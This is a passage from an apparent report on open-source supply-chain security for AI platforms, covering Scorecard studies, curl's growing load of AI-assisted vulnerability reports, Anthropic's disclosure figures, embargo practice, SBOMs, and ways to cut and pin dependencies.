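Zahan and Williams first used regression to estimate how an outcome changes with the total score when the project's age, size, downloads, number of contributors and number of direct dependencies are held constant. The models use the logarithm of the expected outcome, so each coefficient describes a percentage change. The coefficient for open vulnerabilities was −1.4, so one extra point on the total score multiplies the expected count by e^−1.4, or about 0.25, a fall of about 75%.

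They then used propensity-score matching, which tries to compare similar repositories. They split the repositories at the median score and used the same five characteristics to estimate how likely each one was to be in the higher group. They paired high-scoring repositories with low-scoring ones that had a similar estimated likelihood, and weighted the comparison to adjust for remaining differences.

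| Outcome | Regression coefficient | Change per extra point | Matched estimate, high against low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vulnerabilities | −1.4 | About 75% fewer | −1.9 |
| Update time | −0.2 | About 18% shorter | −0.5 |
| Repair time | −0.1 | About 10% shorter | +74.7 |

The paper gives no units for the matched estimates, so their directions are safer to use than their sizes. If −0.5 meant half a day, it would be trivial compared with the mean of 634 days. Zahan and Williams converted vulnerability counts and update times to logarithms when preparing the data, so the first two estimates may be on that scale, while +74.7 is presumably in days.

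The result for vulnerabilities has a bigger problem. Scorecard's total includes the Vulnerabilities check, and Zahan and Williams do not describe removing it, so the link between the total and vulnerabilities probably exists partly because the total already counts them. Many npm repositories have no GitHub build steps, so about ten checks count toward their total. In such a repository, a drop from ten to zero on Vulnerabilities alone lowers the total by 1.3 points, which is a lot when nine projects in ten score 3.6 or less.

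The outcome also mixes flaws in a project's own code with flaws in its dependencies. A project that updates its dependencies promptly will have fewer open vulnerabilities even if its own code is no safer than other projects' code. The study is therefore better evidence that high-scoring projects keep their dependencies current than that they write safer code.

The two methods gave opposite results for repair time. Regression linked higher scores to faster repairs, but high-scoring projects were slower in the matched comparison. When Zahan and Williams divided the projects into groups, high scores were linked to slower repairs in projects that were smaller or older, or had fewer contributors, dependencies or downloads, and to faster repairs in larger, newer and busier projects.

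Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices create extra work that small projects struggle to handle. This is plausible, since a project that requires approval also requires it for updates. But repair time is measured over a package's whole life, while the score describes the project on one day. An old project that adopted good practices last year could score well even though its repair time still includes earlier delays, which could also explain a link between high scores and slow repairs.

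The results for individual practices are even less consistent. In the matched comparisons, Branch-Protection was associated with fewer open vulnerabilities but slower updates. Code-Review was associated with more open vulnerabilities, slower updates and slower repairs. Zahan and Williams interpret the extra vulnerabilities as a sign that people who review code find and report more flaws.

That could explain some vulnerabilities in a project's own code. It explains vulnerabilities in dependencies less well, because reviewers mostly read changes to their own project, and it doesn't explain the slower updates. Reviewed projects may also be more complex in ways the matching missed. The matching accounted for direct dependencies but not transitive ones, which can add many known vulnerabilities. The study therefore isn't good evidence that review makes code less secure, though it doesn't show that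 review improves security either.

An earlier study, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022), examined 2,422 npm and PyPI packages and found that each extra point in the total score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The total score explained only 4% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities between packages.

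The two studies contradict each other less directly than their opposite signs suggest. The 2022 study included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, and it counted every vulnerability ever reported in the package itself, including fixed ones. Its packages averaged 72 million downloads, and it did not adjust for popularity. Researchers and attackers look harder at popular packages, and popular projects are more likely to have the people and money for good practices, so popularity alone could produce the positive link.

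Zahan and Williams corrected several of these problems by using a larger sample, adjusting for project characteristics and counting the vulnerabilities open at the time. But their data are a single snapshot, so they cannot show whether a project adopted a practice before its results improved. The data also cover only npm, whereas many AI components are Python packages. Neither study measured a team's money or security expertise. A company that pays its developers can afford both a second reviewer and prompt updates, so matching on age, size and downloads cannot fully separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the money.

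## Handling more vulnerability reports than a small team can fix

Besides reviewing new changes, maintainers have to deal with flaws that outsiders find in code they have already released. In 2026, AI tools made those flaws much easier to find, but confirming and fixing them still depends on a few people. The fullest public record of this comes from curl, a library and command-line tool for transferring data over the internet. curl is not an AI component, and it has more help than most small projects because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full-time. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

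### From a private report to a public advisory

The disclosure policy of curl describes a fairly typical process for a serious flaw:

1. **Receipt.** A researcher submits the report privately on HackerOne, a website for handling vulnerability reports. Someone on curl's security team replies, so the researcher knows that a person has seen it.
2. **Reproduction.** The team investigates the claim, normally by trying to trigger the flaw. If the claim is wrong or the behaviour is intended, the team rejects the report and explains why.
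3. **Severity.** The team chooses low, medium, high or critical, depending on how hard the flaw is to exploit and what an attacker would gain.
4. **Fix.** The team writes and tests the fix in a private copy of the code.
5. **Advisory.** The team works out which versions contain the flaw, drafts the public notice and assigns a CVE number.
6. **Release.** The team warns Linux distributors up to seven days ahead, moves the fix into the public code during the last 48 hours, and then publishes the release and the advisory.

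Until the release, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, an arrangement called an embargo.

Anyone can report a vulnerability, but very few people can handle the report. Someone who knows the code has to judge whether the flaw is real and how much it matters, and someone with publishing rights has to release the fix. In many small projects, the same person has to do both.

### How a backlog grows

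Suppose two maintainers can each spend 15 hours a week on security reports. They need four hours to assess each report, within the two to eight hours that Techzine gives for unstructured AI-written reports. One report in seven describes a real vulnerability, and the maintainers need an assumed 12 more hours to fix it, write the advisory and publish the release.

Each report then takes an average of 4 + 12 ÷ 7 hours, or about 5.7 hours. With 30 hours a week, the team can handle about 5.25 reports, and the rest join the backlog.

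| Situation | Reports per week | Hours needed | Hours available | Backlog after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few reports | 2 | 11 | 30 | None |
| Many reports | 7 | 40 | 30 | 18 |
| Many reports, one maintainer away | 7 | 40 | 15 | 44 |
| Many reports, each taking 2 hours to assess | 7 | 26 | 30 | None |

The first two rows use curl's actual numbers. In an e-mail of 11 April, Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports that week, and the team confirmed one of them. In 2024, curl received roughly two a week. In the second row, after ten weeks, a new report waits more than three weeks before anyone opens it.

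Reports also arrive in bursts. On a public holiday in May, curl received 18 within 24 hours, which Stenberg (2026) compared with two months' worth two years earlier. The team in the last row has four spare hours a week, so it would need about 17 weeks to clear such a burst. The real load is heavier, because the calculation leaves out ordinary bugs that researchers report as vulnerabilities, which also need fixing.

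### Better reports, and more of them

Until early 2026, curl's main problem was junk reports. Its bug bounty paid researchers for valid reports, but people were submitting AI-generated claims they had not checked. According to LWN, Stenberg added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. curl ended the bounty in January and briefly took reports on GitHub. Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again* that the move to GitHub was a mistake and that curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards.

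Most of the junk reports then disappeared. By April the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common, even though almost every report now involved AI. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but it can't fully explain the change. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) describes informally asking other maintainers, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Python, Django, Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. Aniszczyk and colleagues also saw a marked improvement a few months into the year. Better tools are therefore the likelier cause.

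Most reports are still not vulnerabilities. Of Greg Kroah-Hartman's 30 reports, four (13%) were real flaws, which is close to curl's rate. According to a second-hand account in Techzine, the other 26 were redundant, would have broken something else, or relied on outdated training data. A large share of the reports curl rejects describe real bugs that aren't security problems.

Better reports can take more time than junk, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to work through a long, plausible argument. In late May, curl had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and Stenberg (2026) put the number at 18 by 12 June. In April he had guessed that curl might publish close to 50 for the whole year, but the team had confirmed 81 by November.

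### Anthropic's figures

*Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the largest published set of numbers on what happens to flaws found by automated tools. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

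Atlantic Council researchers repeated the May figures in June. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the wording from 22 May. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the counts to include its other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
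| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period. At that pace, clearing the existing backlog alone would take almost four years.

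That projection is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports are recent and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an advisory. The two columns are also not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). But Anthropic attributes part of the low patch count to overloaded maintainers, some of whom asked it to send reports more slowly. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

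Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. At the time, the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A small team normally starts with the most serious reports, which it can't do if nearly every report is rated serious.

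Anthropic's accuracy figures measure how many findings are real, including ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix, but the maintainer has to judge whether a finding endangers users. By November the security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed as real. That month a separate Anthropic service, OSS Scanner, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the team accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, classed 36 of the others as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. The scanner therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, which is close to the firms' rate.

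### Does more discovery make users safer?

One view is that more vulnerability reports make software safer, because the flaws were already there and a report gets them fixed. The best example from curl is a flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic found using OSS Scanner. A malicious server might be able to run code on a machine that was uploading data to it, although Stenberg thought a crash was far more likely. Tong reported the flaw on 15 September, the team confirmed it within hours, and a fixed version came out on 14 October, two weeks earlier than planned. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

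The opposing view is that flaws are now disclosed faster than they are fixed, which leaves users exposed. The Atlantic Council argues that efforts to secure open source purely by finding and disclosing flaws are likely to fail if they ignore whether projects can respond. A recent case in the programming language PHP shows how long a serious report can wait. According to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, researchers at the security firm Wiz confirmed that they could take over websites without logging in and reported this on 24 August. PHP's team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released a fix on 21 October. Demonstration attacks were circulating more widely that day.

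The disagreement depends mostly on whether attackers would find the same flaws anyway. If they wouldn't, an unreported flaw does little harm, while a report that maintainers can't act on adds danger once its details become public. But leaving a flaw unreported protects nobody if attackers would find it themselves. The evidence suggests that flaws are often rediscovered. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and duplicate reports are now common. Attackers can use similar tools, so a pause in reporting would probably not keep users safe for long.

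But a report only helps if somebody has time to act on it. Anthropic says companies used its tools to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks, and that they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers. The case for finding more vulnerabilities is therefore strong for a staffed project like Firefox and much weaker for a document loader maintained by two people, unless the finder also helps with the repair. None of these counts measures whether attacks on users have become more or less common.

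### Fixes that give the flaw away

Someone who compares the code before and after a public fix can often work out what was wrong. This used to take enough skill and time that maintainers could discuss a patch openly for a few days before releasing it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, argues that maintainers can no longer count on having those few days.

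Willison (2026) quotes his account of a patch that developers had shared for discussion. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that tested for path traversal. Automated programs send such requests to public websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. Even if it was, he says he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that his own AI agents found it when he told them roughly what it was about. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), he concluded that patches and releases need to be faster. Users also have to install the fix quickly.

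Stenberg described how curl's developers used to put fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws in the public code without mentioning security, then announce the vulnerability with the next release, up to eight weeks later. This common shortcut worked only while nobody was examining every change for hidden security fixes.

Since 26 October, curl has handled low and medium flaws entirely in public, labelled as possible vulnerabilities. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. His main reason for the change is that the maintainers were overwhelmed, and public reports let outsiders help to assess flaws and check fixes. Over 90% of submissions fall below high severity, so the team can keep secret only the few serious flaws that need it. For those, a small project can follow curl's older rule and publish the fix only when the release is ready.

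Other maintainers doubt that embargoes are worth the effort for machine-found flaws. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw that a language model had found. In another message, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he described his projects' processes as "bursting at the seams". A later message on the list pointed to similar conclusions among the developers of the Linux kernel and of several servers that look up internet addresses.

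Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also shortens the target for publishing flaws, from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and a maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. For the overloaded team in the earlier calculation, a report might wait more than three weeks before anyone reads it, which leaves about a week to write, test and release the fix. Maintainers who read the most severe reports first would have longer to fix those flaws, but they need severity ratings they can trust.

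### What helps a small team

A security policy that includes a threat model lets maintainers settle many reports without arguing each one from scratch. Under curl's policy, an attack by a malicious server that does no more than crash curl is usually treated as an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability, because such a server can already disrupt a transfer in other ways. The policy also excludes flaws in test code, flaws in experimental features that are off by default, and minor flaws that exist only in versions more than three years old.

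The maintainer of a document loader might write a security policy that treats a file that crashes the worker as a bug and a file that exposes another user's document as a vulnerability. Such a policy can exclude too much. Ray's developers used similar reasoning to exclude unauthenticated access, and attackers exploited it.

Requiring steps that reproduce the flaw probably saves the most time. In the earlier calculation, halving the assessment time saves 14 hours a week, while halving the repair time saves six, because every report needs assessment and few need a security fix. Stenberg asks for a small program that triggers the flaw, the versions it affects, and a short opening paragraph in the reporter's own words. He argues that someone who can't write that paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw. The maintainer can later turn the program into a permanent test.

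Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, went further and now requires a minimum reputation score from people who report through HackerOne. It normally received six or seven reports a month but got more than 30 between mid-December and mid-January, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up*. The score requirement could turn away a newcomer who has found something serious, so Node.js lets people without the score raise a problem in a chat channel first.

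A proposed patch also helps if the reporter has tested it with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. In the OSS Scanner batch, some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the report and write the fix. In the one completely wrong report, the suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. An AI-written fix therefore needs the same review as any other change, ideally from someone who knows why the old code was written as it was. Stenberg still considers a patch valuable if it gets 80% of the way to a fix.

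Projects can also share staff who reproduce reports, remove duplicates and correct inflated severity ratings. If such staff took over all the assessments in the earlier example, the two maintainers would have only about 12 hours of work left each week. There is little evidence that this works in practice. The OpenJS Foundation calls the effect of its funded security staff "immediate and measurable" but publishes no measurements. Such staff are also in limited supply, even with $12.5 million from seven technology companies for this sort of help. Anthropic pays six outside firms to check its findings but still sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

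If a team still doesn't have enough time to handle its reports, it can stop accepting new ones for a while. curl did this throughout July 2026. Stenberg (2026) recalls getting only one report during the break, at his private e-mail address, and he ignored it. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and paying customers still received support. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. A project with less thoroughly tested code would take a bigger risk, and it should at least leave a way to report flaws that attackers are already using.

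A maintainer who can no longer fix serious flaws should declare the project unmaintained. There seems to be no good study of how well this works, but it is more honest than keeping a security address that nobody reads. The maintainer can mark the repository and registry page as unmaintained, list the known unfixed flaws, and name a good alternative if there is one. Operators then know they must replace the component or patch it themselves. Handing the project to the first volunteer who offers is riskier, as the event-stream case showed.

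## Counting and cutting dependencies

An operator can act on an advisory or a notice that a project is unmaintained only if they know the platform contains the component. Configuration files are a poor guide because they name only direct dependencies. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* cites research in which each declared dependency brought in a median of eight to ten more packages. The operator needs a full list of dependencies before deciding which to remove.

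### Making the inventory

The operator installs each service in an empty environment, exactly as the build pipeline does. The package manager installs the whole dependency tree, and the operator saves the name and exact version of every package. A software bill of materials (SBOM) tool writes this list in a standard format that scanners can compare with vulnerability databases. When an advisory appears, the operator can search the saved SBOMs to find which services contain the affected version. The pipeline should produce a new SBOM with every release, since an old one soon stops matching the running software.

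The operator then marks where each package runs.

| Where it runs | How to tell | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In production | The running service loads it | Vulnerabilities and malicious releases |
| At build time only | It is on the build machine but not in the finished service | A malicious release that steals the pipeline's credentials or alters the product |
| Nowhere | No code loads it | A malicious release that runs during installation |

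The operator can sort the packages by comparing those installed on the build machine with those installed in production, and by recording which ones the service loads while its tests run. A package that handles a rare file type may look unused in these tests, so someone who knows the service should check the third group by hand.

Zorz reports a warning from a group of security researchers that an SBOM shows which components are present, but not whether each one is maintained, funded, secure or abandoned. For each component, the operator can add the date of the last release, the number of publishing accounts, and the name of the colleague responsible for it.

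An SBOM can also miss components. Some Python packages include compiled copies of libraries written in other languages, and the package manager does not list these copies. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, looked for them in the 100,000 most popular Python packages. Only 1,878 contained such copies, but 28% were affected once the researchers included dependencies.

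Scanners either ignore these copies or check only their version numbers, which can mislead because Linux distributors often add a security fix to an old version without changing the original project's version number. Alexopoulos and colleagues built a tool that identifies exactly where each copy came from, and compared it with four existing approaches. At best, 32.9% of the vulnerabilities those approaches reported were real.

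The researchers then checked the latest version of each package for ten known vulnerabilities. They found 39 packages with a vulnerable copy and another 312 whose code could reach the faulty function through a dependency. An operator who relies only on the package manager's list would not know these libraries were there.

### How the number of packages affects risk

A simple formula shows why a long list is a problem. Let p be the chance that a particular package publishes a malicious release within a year and the platform installs it. The chance that this does not happen is 1 − p. If the platform has n packages and they are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of them causes trouble is:

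P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p were 0.0005, or one in 2,000, P would be about 4.9% with 100 packages and about 18% with 400. Removing 100 of those 400 packages would lower P to about 14%. This value of p is invented to illustrate the formula, and the true value is unknown.

Packages are not really independent, because one person often publishes several. If 100 people each published four of the 400 packages, and stolen accounts were the only danger, the risk would depend on the number of accounts, which is 100. With the same assumed p for each account, the risk would be 4.9% instead of 18%, but a single theft could compromise four packages at once. On npm in 2018, publishing rights were so concentrated that 20 maintainers could reach more than half of all packages.

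There can also be more accounts than packages. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* reports that installing Pydantic, a widely used data-checking library, brings in five packages with 14 publishing accounts between them. Across the 39 libraries in the study, there were 88 packages and 128 accounts. With the assumed p, the risk is 4.3% if p applies to each package and 6.2% if it applies to each account, so an operator should count both.

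The formula is less suitable for vulnerabilities, because a flaw in a function that the platform never calls may be harmless. GitHub's alerts show developers that they depend on a vulnerable package, but not whether their code calls the faulty function. *PyCG* (2021) describes a tool that maps which functions in a Python program call which others, so developers can check this. An operator can use such a map to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The map offers little protection against a malicious release, which can run its code as soon as someone installs or loads the package.

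### Where known vulnerabilities are concentrated

In a study of 52 open-source language-model repositories published in August 2025, Liu and colleagues found that vulnerabilities are unevenly spread. They searched each repository's code for the packages it imports and looked up those packages in a commercial vulnerability database. This method misses packages that only other packages import, so the real dependency trees are larger.

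They found 890 vulnerabilities, 632 of them (71%) in three packages: the machine-learning framework TensorFlow, the web framework Django, and Ansible, which automates server administration. In 2021, the year with the most disclosures, TensorFlow accounted for 200 of the 239.

Because a few large packages dominate the data, the study's median of 56.2 months before disclosure may describe TensorFlow better than it describes AI packages in general. Removing TensorFlow from a platform that doesn't use it would make a scan report much shorter, but a small package with no reported flaws isn't necessarily safer.

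Liu and colleagues report that 75.8% of repositories (25 of 33) allowed a vulnerable version, but elsewhere they give the number of repositories that listed their dependencies as 30, which would raise the share to 83%. Of the requirements that specified an exact version, 19.8% were vulnerable, compared with 28.5% of those that accepted a range. The figure for ranges probably overstates the danger. Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, but a new installation normally gets the newest version in the range, which may already contain the fix.

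Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted a change that addressed a vulnerability, and most of those changes just updated a dependency. When projects did update, they did so a median of 11 days after the fixed version came out.

A single flaw in an npm package can spread to many others. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, took a random sample of about 1.08 million packages from a September 2023 list and traced the dependencies of each. In 21.6% of the sampled packages, the package or something it depended on had a known vulnerability. They counted 2.15 million instances, where one flaw in 1,000 packages counts as 1,000 instances. Just 23 vulnerabilities accounted for half of the instances.

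The most common vulnerability, CVE-2023-44270, affected 24,882 packages. It is a flaw in PostCSS, a tool that developers normally use to process a website's styles while building it. The affected packages averaged 812 dependencies each, and their dependency trees were widest four to six levels down. Many probably list development tools among the packages they need to run. Robinson and colleagues advise developers to keep development tools separate from those packages and to remove unused libraries regularly.

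Fixing the 20 most common vulnerabilities everywhere would remove 47% of the instances but would rid only 16% of the affected packages of all known vulnerabilities. An operator who starts with the most common flaws can likewise expect the scan report to shrink quickly at first, then much more slowly. The counts also include vulnerabilities in code that never runs.

### Five ways to cut dependencies

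Removing unused packages is usually the easiest way to cut dependencies. Developers seldom need these packages later, though they may hesitate to remove them in case they do. Soto-Valero, Durieux and Baudry (2021), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies*, followed 435 Java projects and found that 89.2% of unused direct dependencies stayed unused in every later version. Developers still spent time updating unused packages, which accounted for 22% of dependency updates. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports similar waste in npm projects, where unused packages caused more than 55% of the automated build time associated with dependency updates.

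Entries for unused dependencies are easy to miss because a project may list its dependencies in several files. The softlayer-python project, for example, has four configuration files and kept a table-formatting package after its code had stopped using it. *PyTrim* (2025) describes a tool that finds such entries and deletes them from every file. The main work is testing, since a program can compute the name of a package to load while it is running, and a search of the code may miss that use.

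Unused transitive dependencies are harder to remove because another package declares them. *A Comprehensive Study of Bloated Dependencies in the Maven Ecosystem* (2020) found that 75.1% of the Java dependencies it examined were unused, most of them transitive. Project developers answered 21 of the study's removal proposals and accepted 18, which removed 131 dependencies. An operator can make similar proposals, though this adds to the maintainers' work.

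Some tools go further and strip unused code from the packages that remain, which is called debloating. This is riskier than removing a whole package. In one experiment with 988 Java projects, 19% failed to compile or failed their tests with the stripped library. *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) concludes that these tools need improvement before they can reliably avoid crashes and changes in behaviour.

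The next option is to install a package without its optional extras, which are groups of dependencies for features that only some users need. LiteLLM, for instance, puts the packages for its gateway server in an extra, so an application that uses LiteLLM only as a library can leave them out. This takes almost no effort, but a missing extra may cause an error only when someone first uses the feature that needs it, so the tests should cover every feature the platform offers.

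For a simple task, a team can also replace a large framework with direct calls to the model provider's interface. If the university's assistant always extracts the contract's text, searches the policy and asks the model to compare the two, a short program can run those steps in order. The team then has to write its own retries, time limits and logging, and adapt the program when the provider changes its interface. It also loses features such as LangGraph's saved state. If the team ends up rebuilding most of the framework, it has gained little, and fewer people will be looking for mistakes in the code.

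Copying a small function into the platform's own code avoids installing a whole package for a few lines. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) points out that the copy is still based on the original project's code, so it includes any flaw in the function. The operator receives no fixes for the copy, and scanners will probably not recognise it, as happened when inference servers copied an unsafe function from one another. The operator should record the source, version and date in the SBOM and check the original project's advisories. Copying works best for short functions that rarely change and don't handle outsiders' data. A version written in-house avoids the original's flaws but may have worse ones, and people outside the organisation are unlikely to look for them.

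Finally, the operator can split a service so that each part has only the packages and credentials it needs. Suppose a platform runs all 400 of its packages in one program that also holds the keys to every model provider. With the assumed p of 0.0005, moving the keys to a separate gateway with 100 packages lowers the chance that a malicious release runs beside them from 18% to 4.9%. The chance of a malicious release somewhere on the platform stays at 18%, or rises if the gateway needs additional packages. The operator must also update another program and protect another connection.

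### An example with an agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets AI agents send each other messages and tasks. The university's assistant might use a Python package for A2A to pass difficult contracts to an agent in the legal department. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* compares such a package with a replacement from zerodep, a collection of 44 single-file modules that use only Python's standard library. Zerodep's developers wrote the modules with the help of language models.

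| | A2A package | Single-file replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party packages installed | 7, including the A2A package | 0 |
| Size on disk | 9.2 MB | 71 KB |
| Who fixes flaws | The packages' maintainers | zerodep's developers, if the operator copies in their updates; otherwise the operator |

Before switching, the university would list the A2A features it uses and check that the replacement supports them. It would then send the same messages through both versions, compare the results, remove the old package and count the installed packages again. The total may fall by fewer than seven because other parts of the platform may need some of the same packages.

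Removing all seven packages lowers a large platform's risk only slightly. With the assumed p, going from 400 packages to 393 reduces the yearly risk from about 18.1% to 17.8%. The operator also still has to trust whoever wrote the new file. The study counts zero outside maintainers for zerodep because nobody installs its modules from PyPI, but its developers could still make mistakes or lose control of their accounts. Copying the file once protects the platform from later tampering, but the platform also misses later fixes.

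Compatibility may be a bigger problem. All 44 modules passed their own tests, but the results were less consistent on separate tests that the language models had not seen. The module for reading YAML configuration files passed all 67 of these tests, while the one for retrying failed operations passed seven of 36. In 33 of 40 modules, the tests expected names that the replacement did not use. The study attributes these failures mainly to incomplete specifications that omitted the names. An application written for the original would still need changes to work with the replacement.

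Some libraries are poor candidates for replacement. zerodep's pure-Python version of AES encryption was 300 to 17,000 times slower than the compiled library. Performance recovered when the module called the encryption software already installed on the system, but it then depended on an outside component again. Subtle mistakes in encryption code can also go unnoticed because the program still appears to work.

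### Does removal make a platform more secure?

Several studies have measured how removing unneeded software affects the number of known vulnerabilities. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined 15 containers that trained, adjusted or ran machine-learning models. The researchers recorded which files each task used and deleted the rest. The containers shrank by 36% to 80%, and the number of known vulnerabilities fell by 66% to 99%. The researchers tested three of the containers in more detail and found that they performed as well as before, although a different task might have needed some of the deleted files.

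The fall in the vulnerability count probably exaggerates the gain in security. In one container, the count fell from 887 to eight, but a single package, linux-libc-dev, accounted for 462 of the original vulnerabilities. That package contains definitions that developers use to compile programs for Linux. Most of those flaws would matter in the running core of the operating system, which the package does not contain. Removing it therefore makes the scan report much shorter but blocks few attacks.

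The machine-learning packages took up most of the space in these containers but had few reported vulnerabilities. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the packages were safer or because fewer people had examined them. Counting known vulnerabilities cannot measure what an operator gains by removing code that nobody has checked.

In the zerodep comparison, none of the 39 original libraries had a known vulnerability in the versions tested, so replacing them could not improve a scan result. The study instead counts packages, accounts and lines of code, which it describes as proxies for exposure rather than measures of how easy the software is to attack.

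No study seems to compare how often attackers succeed against similar platforms with many and few dependencies. Such a study would be difficult because successful attacks are rare and many victims do not report them. For malicious releases, though, part of the benefit of removing dependencies is clear without one. A platform that had removed Ultralytics before the attack could not have installed the version that mined cryptocurrency, whereas one that kept an unused copy could have received it in a routine update.

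## Deciding when to update and when to wait

After cutting a platform's dependencies, the operator must still decide when to update the packages that remain. Updating quickly fixes known flaws sooner but increases the risk of installing a malicious release before it is detected. Many teams seem to leave the timing to chance. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations the security company examined had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Some presumably wanted the new version that day, but others probably got it because their configuration accepted the newest release.

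### Version ranges, pinning and lock files

Most packages label their releases with three numbers, such as 1.4.2. Under a convention called semantic versioning, developers raise the last number for bug fixes, the middle one for new features and the first one for changes that may break other people's code. A project can therefore accept a range, such as anything from 1.4.2 up to but not including 2.0.0. Each fresh installation takes the newest version in that range, so the project automatically receives fixes as well as any malicious releases.

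Pinning stops both, but a project can normally pin only its direct dependencies. Other developers chose the version ranges for its indirect dependencies, and most of those ranges accept new versions automatically.

A lock file records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, so the package manager installs the same versions next time. npm uses lock files, as do the Python tools Poetry and uv. Lock files normally also hold a hash of each download, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the download changes. If a registry or a company's internal copy of it delivers a different file under the same version number, the installation stops. A hash can't reveal harmful code that was already in the download when the developer created the lock file.

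The build pipeline has to use the lock file, ideally in a mode that fails when the lock file does not match the configuration. Otherwise a build may resolve the dependency tree again and pick up new releases that nobody chose.

### When pinning increases exposure

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested whether pinning direct dependencies protects npm projects from malicious releases. The study used an undocumented npm option to simulate what 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories would have installed on five dates over 12 months, starting in September 2022. It then repeated the simulation with every direct dependency pinned, assuming that nobody updated the pins during the year.

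One study measured exposure by counting the floating version ranges in each dependency tree, since each one could let in a malicious release automatically. Pinning lowered the average number of these ranges only from 432 to 428. It also raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.1 to 2.7, and the number of outdated direct dependencies from 6.0 to 8.8.

The effect of pinning depended on the size of the tree. In the regression model, pinning multiplies the number of floating ranges by roughly e^(−0.519 + 0.084 × ln n), where n is the number of packages in the tree.

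| Packages in the tree | Floating ranges after pinning direct dependencies |
|---|---|
| 50 | 17% fewer |
| 150 | 9% fewer |
| 498 | No change |
| 1,000 | 6% more |

Above 498 packages, pinning made exposure worse, and 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample were that large.

The increase comes from how npm handles conflicting requirements. Suppose an application uses a date library and a calendar package that needs version 1.4 or later of that library. If the application accepts any 1.x version, npm can install one copy of the newest 1.x release for both. If the application pins version 1.2, npm has to install 1.2 for the application and a newer copy for the calendar package. Each copy brings its own dependencies, many with floating version ranges. An attacker who publishes a harmful version of the date library can still reach the application through the calendar package.

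The study counts opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and it treats every floating range as equally dangerous. The changes it finds are also modest for most dependency trees. The study is therefore stronger evidence that pinning direct dependencies achieves little on npm than that pinning does serious harm.

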